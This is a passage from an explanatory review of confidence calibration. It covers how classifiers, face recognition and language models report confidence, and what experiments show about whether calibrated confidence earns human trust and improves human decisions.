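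However, an unusual input does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer, and in the two-worlds example the overhead images look equally unusual in both worlds. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must rely on assumptions instead. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model with general-purpose image models and uses the deployed model's confidence to set the scale for theirs. The paper acknowledges that the deployed model typically becomes somewhat overconfident after a change, which is the fault an analyst would want to detect.

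When the inputs change, premise 1 holds only if somebody keeps labelling a sample of new cases. The sample can be small if the error is as large as the Air Force program's.

### Face recognition scores are not probabilities

Some systems produce a number that looks like a probability but is not one. A face recognition program turns each face into a long list of numbers and scores a pair of faces by how close their lists are. Police choose a threshold and treat pairs that score above it as possible matches. The score may run from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%, but police cannot use it to judge how likely a match is to be right unless they know how many faces the program searched.

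Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the program wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. A search of 100,000 faces will then return about 10 strangers. Suppose also that the wanted man is in the database half the time, and that the program finds him in 95% of those searches. A search then returns, on average, 0.475 right matches and 10 wrong ones, so about 4.5% of all matches are right. With a database of 1,000 faces, a search would return an average of only 0.1 wrong matches, and 83% of matches would be right. The Bayes correction applies here too, since a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,500, but each face in the larger database starts with only a 1 in 200,000 chance of being the wanted man's.

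In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition program to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default threshold of 80%, the program wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. A higher threshold reduces false matches, but neither percentage is the probability that a match is correct. The test made about 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 had one false match, the false match rate was about 1 in 480,000. Even that rate produced false matches for about 5% of Congress, because the program compared each member with 25,000 photographs.

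Official tests can supply the error rates that a similarity score lacks. The *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested a system that London's Metropolitan Police uses to compare passers-by with a watch list. At a threshold of 0.6, the system raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the list held 10,000 faces, and for about 1 in 60,000 when it held 1,000. At lower thresholds, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many programs' false match rates differed 10- to 100-fold between demographic groups. The same threshold can therefore carry very different risks for different people, even within one database.

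### Three kinds of confidence from a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a further difficulty, because engineers can get several different confidence figures for the same answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Combining the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a token probability, which measures how likely the model was to produce that wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that always names the capital of France correctly may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

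Stated confidence is a figure or phrase the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates it like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. It does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. Chatbot users generally see only what the model writes, so well-calibrated token probabilities do not help them.

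Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence for the same answers from five small open models on four question sets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. But the token probabilities depended heavily on the text placed before the answer. They averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. As a result, the same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt, though the average ECE hardly changed. In 8 of the 20, the choice of preceding text changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower ECE.

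There is less evidence on agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 audit of agreement as a confidence signal, tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Being right had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with the probability the model gave to the token "True" when asked about its own answer. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the audit concludes that none of the three signals is reliable enough on its own for deciding which answers to withhold.

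### Stated confidence in models of 2025 and 2026

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known in people. It can arise whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

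To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked each model to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used official life tables to find the true chance. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was under 10%. Models designed to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated over the whole test, averaging an ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

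Brier scores vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a certain place at a certain time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of the newest. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak benchmark for human performance.

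Newer models can still be badly overconfident on work that resembles an analyst's. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models were given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly in the 90–100% band, but it was right on only 65% of the 20 answers it gave with 80–89% confidence. Adding irrelevant documents made it slightly overconfident in the 90–100% band as well.

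These figures probably overstate the problem. Sánchez, who works for a company developing this kind of audit, found that his grading program sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". At first, 72% of the six models' wrong answers among irrelevant documents appeared to have confidence scores of 80% or more. After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about half.

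Tied scores are a separate problem, because no confidence floor can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, tested five general models on questions about business documents and online safety, and found that each gave the same maximal confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a stronger version of this pattern in small models, which report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong.

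Jothi's own Beveridge models, released in October 2026, score a fixed list of options instead of writing a confidence figure. They turn the scores into probabilities and correct these with a temperature for each type of question. Their ECE was between 0.011 and 0.034 on most of the tests for which he reports it, with two large exceptions. On customer-support requests, which were outside its training, the larger model gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, but only 88.3% of those were right (ECE 0.105). On a public set of typed questions, the smaller model was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.170.

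Jothi assessed his own models, partly on test sets he had generated. He also gave the general models a single prompt format and turned their reasoning off or set it low, which may have hurt their results, since reasoning models did better on the life-table test. His results are good evidence that stated confidence can come in useless blocks, but weaker evidence that the Beveridge models would stay calibrated on other people's documents.

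### Why training may reward guessing

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers score answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Training on such scores, or choosing models by them, therefore favours guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes deducting points for errors. With a deduction of t ÷ (1 − t) points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points.

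This accounts for guesses but not for the percentage that a model attaches to them. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does nothing to keep the percentage accurate. A squared penalty like the Brier score's would change that, because a model that is right on 70% of some kind of question would then do best, on average, by stating 70%. *Position* (2026) proposes this sort of training and cites experiments in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) made calibration worse. Reinforcement learning cannot always have this effect, since developers commonly use it to train reasoning models, and these were the better calibrated group on the life-table test.

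Training aimed at confidence improves calibration but does not remove the problem of changed inputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper on such training, tested a score that averages a model's stated confidence over the runs that reach its most common answer. The training cut this score's ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on other kinds. Even after training, the score was slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions than it had been on familiar ones before training.

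## Whether people trust calibrated confidence more

According to premise 2, if a tool's confidence matches its accuracy on the images an analyst sees, she can tell that it matches and will trust the tool accordingly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They kept an AI assistant's accuracy fixed, varied the confidence it displayed, and asked people how much they trusted it.

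### Two experiments with a miscalibrated assistant

In the first experiment, 126 online participants decided whether each of a series of photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time. There were three groups of 42 people, and the script's average confidence was 60% for the first group, 70% for the second and 80% for the third. Its confidence for any single photograph was within 15 points of the group's average. Participants practised on ten photographs, filled in a questionnaire about trust, and then did another 30. They were never told which answers were right.

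On the questionnaire, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident version and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident version answered correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people in both groups thought the AI was well calibrated.

Trust did not differ detectably either. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the confidence score was 4.91 in the underconfident group, 5.11 in the calibrated group and 4.92 in the overconfident group. With only 42 people in each group, a modest effect is still possible. A rough 95% interval for the calibrated score's advantage over the overconfident one runs from −0.2 to 0.6 points. But people in the overconfident group rated their trust above the midpoint of the scale, even though their score overstated the AI's accuracy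 by ten points. This refutes the psychological reading of the claim, that people will not trust a score that doesn't match the AI's accuracy.

The participants had little way of telling whether the AI's confidence was justified. Without the right answers, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working alone on these photographs were right about 65% of the time. Even a person's own judgment may not be an independent check. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved into line with the confidence an AI displayed. If an analyst's confidence rises with the tool's, she loses one of her few ways of noticing that the tool is overconfident.

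Miscalibration still changed what people did. The adoption rate, or how often people switched to the AI's answer, was 57% with calibrated scores, 70% with overconfident ones and 40% with underconfident ones. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group, but by only 7.2 points in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. Because reported trust was almost the same in all three groups, an organisation that only surveyed its analysts about trust would have missed these differences.

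In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task, but the researchers told them before the practice photographs whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was correct, and at the end of practice they saw how accurate the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

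| Average confidence (accuracy always 70%) | Told about calibration? | Trust in the score (1–7) | Trust in the answers (1–7) | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 4.91 | 4.99 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 5.11 | 5.17 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 4.92 | 5.22 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 4.26 | 4.42 | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 4.92 | 5.01 | 59% | 12.5 points |
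| 80% | Yes | 4.18 | 4.42 | 46% | 8.0 points |

About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now identified its fault correctly. This was largely a test of memory, because they had read the answer on a screen and ticked a box to confirm that they understood it. They could not have learned much from feedback on ten photographs, since even twenty answers are often too few to reveal a gap of ten points.

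People who were told that their AI was miscalibrated did trust its score less. Trust in both of these groups was about 0.7 points lower than in the calibrated group, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference (p = 0.012 and 0.004). This is the best support for premise 2 in the two experiments.

However, they also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Some loss of trust was defensible in the overconfident group, since a person who had expected the AI to be right 80% of the time now had reason to expect less. But in the underconfident group, the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence indicated, so the warning should, if anything, have increased people's trust in its answers. Instead, their trust averaged 4.42, compared with 4.99 among people in the first experiment who used the same AI without a warning.

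A person should follow an underconfident AI more often than its scores suggest and an overconfident one less often. Yet the two groups had almost identical adoption rates, 45% and 46%. They seem to have treated the warning as a reason to distrust the AI in general instead of using it to adjust the scores. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a colleague, and see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The warning's wording may also have contributed, because its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap.

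In these experiments, "calibrated" means only that average confidence equals overall accuracy. The script would have met this standard even if its scores had varied at random between 55% and 85%. The stakes were also low, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in medicine or the military. Neither point supports the psychological reading, but both make it risky to assume that analysts would respond as strongly, or as weakly, as these participants did.

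### What people can learn from feedback

An analyst who uses a tool for months may learn what its scores mean even if nobody explains them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each did 50 trials with immediate feedback. On each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for a second, saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

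The AI had four versions, each right half the time. In the standard version, its confidence score was usually above 50% when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The overconfident version raised all the scores, and the underconfident version lowered them. The reversed version gave high scores to wrong answers and low scores to right ones.

| Version | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
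|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who used the overconfident or underconfident version ended up doing as well as those who used the standard one. This is encouraging for analysts with badly calibrated tools, but the miscalibration in the study was much easier to learn than it would be in practice. Under the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the scores, the overconfident AI was right about 26% of the time when it displayed 70%, and about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (discrimination was above 0.99), so participants only had to learn to believe scores of 80% or more and reject the rest.

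The standard version was not calibrated either, in the sense that premise 1 requires. When it displayed 60%, the AI was correct about 96% of the time. So the experiment does not compare a calibrated score with miscalibrated ones. It shows that people can find the point on a scale where correct answers begin, if the scores for correct and wrong answers hardly overlap.

It is harder for an analyst to tell whether a tool's answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time or only 80%. To keep the risk of error at or below 5% either way, she would need to find out whether about 130 such answers were right, and soon enough to connect each result with its score. Li and Steyvers say that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder. An analyst can often check the AI's answer herself, though, which their participants could not do.

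The study also includes a model of how people convert a displayed score into a belief about the AI. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b stands for general trust in the AI and w for sensitivity to its score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means reading 90% as 89%, 80% as 83% and 50% as 65%. Individuals varied a great deal, but the typical participant took high scores almost literally before seeing how the AI performed.

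After each trial, the model computes a surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the believed accuracy. It then changes b by the surprise times a learning rate, and w by the surprise times a separate learning rate times the log-odds of the displayed confidence. If the overconfident AI displays 90% and is wrong, the surprise is −0.89. With that group's average learning rates after errors (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person now reads 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%, so the error has reduced her trust in other scores as well as in 90%.

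That reaction helps when a tool is badly overconfident, but it is excessive when the tool is calibrated. When a tool states 90% confidence, a single error is only twice as likely if such answers are right 80% of the time as if they are right 90% of the time. The learning rates come from people whose AI was overconfident, so a calibrated tool might provoke a milder reaction.

Many people struggled with reversed confidence. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the reversed group judged 60% or fewer of the AI's answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups. By the end, these people's average w had fallen to about zero, meaning they no longer believed the AI more when its confidence was higher. They had in effect stopped using the score, although it carried as much information as the standard version's.

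### Confidence persuades by itself

If people start by taking high scores almost literally, a tool can gain trust just by displaying higher ones. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found something similar with human advisers. They showed people probability forecasts from imaginary financial advisers, and people tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a well-calibrated one. They called this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. It is reasonable when advisers who know more are usually more confident, but it fails when an adviser, or a program, is confident for some other reason.

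In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found the same preference with an AI. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw the answer of a scripted AI, which was right half the time, and a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer, and they rated how useful the advice was from 1 to 4.

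Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Average usefulness was 2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice. The difference between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was five times as large (2.48 versus 1.87). They conclude that people may respond more to an AI's apparent certainty than to its reliability.

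People's tendency to find confident advice more useful looks even less justified given how the puzzles were set up. Of the 15 answers with high or low confidence, 8 were calibrated in this sense and 7 were miscalibrated, so confidence indicated whether an answer was correct about as well as a coin flip would have.

The small advantage for calibrated advice does not establish that people can sense calibration without feedback. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people intuitively notice when confidence and correctness don't fit, but there is a simpler explanation. A right answer to a logic puzzle is often easier to recognise than to find, so participants who saw the right answer may have worked out why it was right and found the advice useful for that reason. The calibrated and miscalibrated advice also came with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles themselves may account for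 some of the difference.

The study also defines calibration for single answers instead of a set, and what it actually varied was discrimination. It found that calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 points and miscalibrated advice by only 2, but this is poor evidence about calibration as engineers measure it.

Confident advisers can also lose their advantage. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses who had made an error in their testimony. The error did more damage to witnesses who had been confident about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. So people do draw conclusions about calibration when they know that a particular confident statement was wrong, which participants in the first city-photograph experiment never knew. But a witness makes only a few statements,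 while a classifier that labels thousands of images will make many confident errors even if it is perfectly calibrated. An analyst who loses as much trust over each one as she would over a witness's error will end up trusting the classifier too little.

A tool can report its uncertainty honestly and still be popular. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a probability or a range of outcomes. An adviser can therefore sound confident while giving a forecast of 70%. This is encouraging for numerical scores, since a display that reads "launcher, 70%" gives a probability without hesitant wording. The low-confidence statements in the puzzle experiment were worded hesitantly,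 which may partly explain why people found that advice less useful.

People using language models may not see a confidence score, so they judge an answer's reliability from its prose, which can mislead them. In experiments led by Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, people overestimated how reliable language models' answers were (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations also made them more confident in an answer, even when it was no more accurate (Steyvers and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2025).

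The researchers then reworded the answers to match the model's internal confidence. When confidence was low, the answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A". People's beliefs about which answers were right became more accurate. This partly supports premise 2, because people's trust matched the model's accuracy more closely once the wording did too. But this happened because people believed the wording, and nothing in the result suggests that they would have noticed if the model had used the same phrases at the wrong times.

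### Acceptance by professionals

The participants in all these experiments were volunteers from the general public or online workers. Professionals know their subject and have more to lose, so they might judge a confidence score better. Records of how often they override a tool are one possible source of evidence.

Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors override 2% of a diagnostic tool's recommendations when its confidence is between 90% and 99%, and 40% when its confidence is below 70%. These records show that doctors override the tool less often when it displays higher confidence, but not that calibration has earned their trust. In the city-photograph experiment, participants relied on the AI more when it displayed higher numbers, even though its accuracy had not changed.

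The doctors may not have used the tool's confidence score. Cases on which a tool is highly confident tend to be easy, and if doctors working alone would have reached the same diagnosis 98% of the time, they could override only 2% of recommendations without trusting the tool. Busy doctors may also let a recommendation stand because an override means extra paperwork. To show that calibration reduced overrides, a hospital would have to give comparable doctors the same cases and recommendations, with calibrated scores for some doctors and shifted scores for others. If both groups overrode recommendations marked 95% equally rarely, they would be trusting the score whether or not it was accurate.

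A very low override rate may even be a bad sign. Suppose the hospital's tool gives 1,000 recommendations with an average confidence of 95% and is well calibrated, so that 50 of them are wrong. If doctors override 2% of the recommendations, they reject 20, and at least 30 errors go through. Stronger evidence that the tool is calibrated therefore makes it more certain that the doctors missed most of its mistakes. To find out whether their trust was appropriate, the hospital would need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether doctors rejected them.

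In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) observed healthcare professionals using a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. The system's confidence had only a slight effect on their trust and reliance. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while thinner explanations made the professionals doubt the system and rely too much on their own judgment. The study suggests that professionals want to know why a system reached its answer, which a calibrated score alone does not show. However, it was exploratory and used an early prototype, so it does not establish how clinicians treat a well-tested score.

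### Necessity and sufficiency

In the first city-photograph experiment, people trusted the overconfident AI about as much as the calibrated one, so an AI doesn't have to be calibrated for people to feel that they trust it. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that feeling. A calibrated tool that works on hard images will often display 55% or 60%, and the puzzle experiment suggests that people will find it less useful than a tool that displays 90% without justification. Calibration can increase felt trust when people find out about it from a warning or from errors they can see, but so can confidence, explanations and the look of the system.

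Warranted trust requires calibration if the analyst takes 90% to mean that nine in ten such answers are right. If she only uses the score to decide which answers to accept, she needs a stable relation between score and accuracy, and evidence of what that relation is, but not calibration. For example, a participant who has learned that the overconfident dot-counting AI is usually right at 80% confidence and usually wrong at 70% has good reason to trust it at 80%, even though neither number matches its actual accuracy.

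Calibration is also not sufficient for warranted trust. The first city-photograph experiment came close to the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues suggest, since it gave some people a worse-calibrated AI than others, and trust did not detectably fall. The people with the calibrated AI were right to believe its average score, but only by luck, since they would probably have believed an inflated one too.

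An analyst can do better than that without detecting miscalibration herself if somebody else tests the tool on labelled images like hers and tells her the result. Her trust then depends on the tool's real performance. The second city-photograph experiment shows that the form of the message matters. Its warning gave the direction of the miscalibration and an invented example, and people trusted everything about the AI less. The researchers did not try telling people how often answers at each displayed confidence level had been right. With a message such as "answers marked 90% have been right 75% of the time", an analyst could correct the score without losing trust in the AI's labels.

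## Whether calibrated confidence improves human decisions

Premise 3 is that people make better decisions when calibrated confidence guides their trust. The city-photograph experiment supports this, since people's accuracy rose more with calibrated scores than with miscalibrated ones. Other experiments are less favourable, and many of them compare showing a confidence score with showing none, which doesn't test calibration.

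### Confidence displays for pilots and soldiers

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tested confidence displays well before today's image classifiers existed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence. The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working.

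The participants were professional pilots doing a version of their own job, and stalls are a better measure of success than ratings of trust. But the experiment compared changing confidence with a single overall figure, and did not test calibrated against miscalibrated confidence. It suggests that pilots benefit from knowing which advice to doubt, though they might have learned that from a badly calibrated score with good discrimination. The pilots could also see whether their response to the ice was working, while an analyst who labels a satellite image seldom gets such quick feedback.

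Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid meant to stop soldiers from firing on their own side. The aid identifies a friend by an answering radio signal. If there is no answer, it reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four people used an aid of varying reliability in a simulation, and the half who knew how reliable it was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) tested ways of displaying this reliability and favoured displays that combine it with the target's identity. Both studies gave people accurate figures, so they show that people can use such information, but not how much harm inaccurate figures would do.

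### When people and models find the same cases hard

People can follow a tool's advice more often when it is reliable and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this with 72 online workers. For each case, a worker read eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, the workers did 40 more in which they answered alone, then chose between their own answer and a model's, and then learned which was right. They earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

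Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy. Workers who saw them chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The same pattern appeared when workers had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer. Yet the workers who saw the figures were no more accurate in the end than the others.

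Zhang and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the cases the model found hard and those the workers found hard. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the workers were on average less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. When there are only two possible answers and worker and model disagree, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate on a group of cases is also right in more of the disagreements in that group. The confidence score could therefore contribute almost nothing, because a typical worker would have done best by always taking the model's answer, with 75% accuracy, whether the model's confidence was 55% or 95%.

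The score would have been more useful if the workers had been better than the model on some recognisable group of cases. Suppose a launcher detector is right on 95% of day images and 55% of night images, and an analyst working alone is right on 75% of both. If there are equal numbers of day and night images, she will be right 75% of the time whether she always follows the detector or never does. If she follows it on day images and relies on her own judgement on night images, she will be right 85% of the time. She can work this out from calibrated scores of 95% and 55%, provided that she knows her own accuracy.

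Now suppose the detector displays 99% by day and 90% by night. Its scores still distinguish day images from night images, but an analyst who believes them will follow the detector on every image and lose the ten points, so calibration matters here. It would not matter if she were right on 80% of day images and 50% of night images, because she should then follow the detector on both, and either set of scores would lead her to do so.

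Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told the workers who used it that they had information the model lacked. This made no detectable difference to the workers' final accuracy. The model's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point without marital status, so knowing it probably gave workers little help with the cases the model got wrong.

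### The logic puzzles and the meaning of "calibrated"

The largest reported benefit comes from the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) with advice that the researchers called calibrated and by 2 points (0 to 4) with miscalibrated advice. Appropriate reliance, roughly the share of answers in which people made good use of the advice, was 47% with calibrated advice and 25% with miscalibrated advice.

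Two further ratios measure participants' mistakes, and lower is better for both. On puzzles that a participant had right and the AI had wrong, the ratio of right answers given up to right answers kept was 0.14 with calibrated advice and 0.46 with miscalibrated advice. On puzzles that the participant had wrong and the AI had right, the ratio of advice rejected to advice accepted was 0.54 with calibrated advice and 6.29 with miscalibrated advice.

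These large differences follow from how the experiment defined its terms. "Calibrated" meant right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so a "miscalibrated" wrong answer was a highly confident one. For wrong advice, the ratio is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence items, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence items. For right advice, the ratios are nearly identical for calibrated and high-confidence items (0.54 and 0.53) and for miscalibrated and low-confidence items (6.29 and 5.96). The experiment found only that people follow confident advice more, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

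The two sets of items therefore differ in discrimination as much as possible. A real tool with calibrated scores will produce both kinds of item, unless it is always certain and always right. If nine in ten of its answers at 90% confidence are right, the tenth counts as miscalibrated by this definition, even though the tool is working as it should. Temperature scaling could not turn one set into the other, because it would lower the confidence of right and wrong answers together. So the 20-point gain cannot be credited to calibration alone, and the gap between 20 and 2 does not predict what recalibrating a tool would achieve.

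The narrow intervals are also misleading, because they reflect the large number of participants and not the small number of puzzles. If the eight puzzles with calibrated advice happened to be easier to solve with a hint, adding participants would not correct for that.

For the five puzzles with moderately confident advice, appropriate reliance was 43%, only slightly below the 47% for calibrated advice. This suggests that misleading confidence lowered appropriate reliance more than calibrated confidence raised it, though the comparison is again between different puzzles. Participants had little besides the advice to go on. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five answers.

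### What recalibration changed by itself

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested recalibration, a change that engineers can make in practice. They trained neural networks to forecast rain and to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then recalibrated both with isotonic regression, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

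In the rain experiment, 150 online workers saw forecasts for 20 days and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity on each day. In the loan experiment, 175 workers played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the model's probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. Workers in both experiments learned the outcome after each case and rated how much they trusted the model. Each worker saw only one of five versions of the probabilities.

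Calibration alone made little difference. Workers trusted the calibrated version about as much as the uncalibrated one, and the correlation between their ratings and the displayed probabilities was marginally higher with calibration in the rain experiment and slightly lower in the loan experiment. A third version adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people weigh them. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher, so the adjustment made very high probabilities higher and very low ones lower. In both experiments, workers' ratings followed the displayed probabilities significantly more closely with this version than with the calibrated one, though workers did not report trusting it more.

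Trust clearly fell only in the version where outcomes were chosen at random, regardless of the forecasts. After twenty cases with feedback, people could evidently tell that a forecast was worthless, but not that it was off by an average of six to nine points.

These results do not settle whether calibration improves decisions, because correlation is a poor measure of decision quality. If a forecaster added ten points to every chance of rain and people's ratings rose in step, the correlation would stay the same, but people would cancel outdoor plans too often. Isotonic regression also keeps forecasts in the same order, apart from creating ties, so it probably would not change a correlation much. Earnings were a better measure in the loan experiment, where workers gained up to 10 cents for each good decision and lost up to 10 cents for each bad one. Their bonuses averaged $0.31 out of a possible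 $2.00. But Nizri and colleagues judged the five versions by trust and correlation, not by earnings.

### The person's own confidence

In the day-and-night example, the analyst can use the detector's score only if she knows her own accuracy. If she believes she is right on 97% of images, she will overrule the detector even when its calibrated score is 95%.

People's confidence in their own answers seems to affect whether they take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer, which conflicted with theirs in 206 of the cases analysed. With each extra point of confidence, the odds that a student would adopt the AI's answer fell by 42% (odds ratio 0.58,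 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75), after allowing for whether the student and the AI were right.

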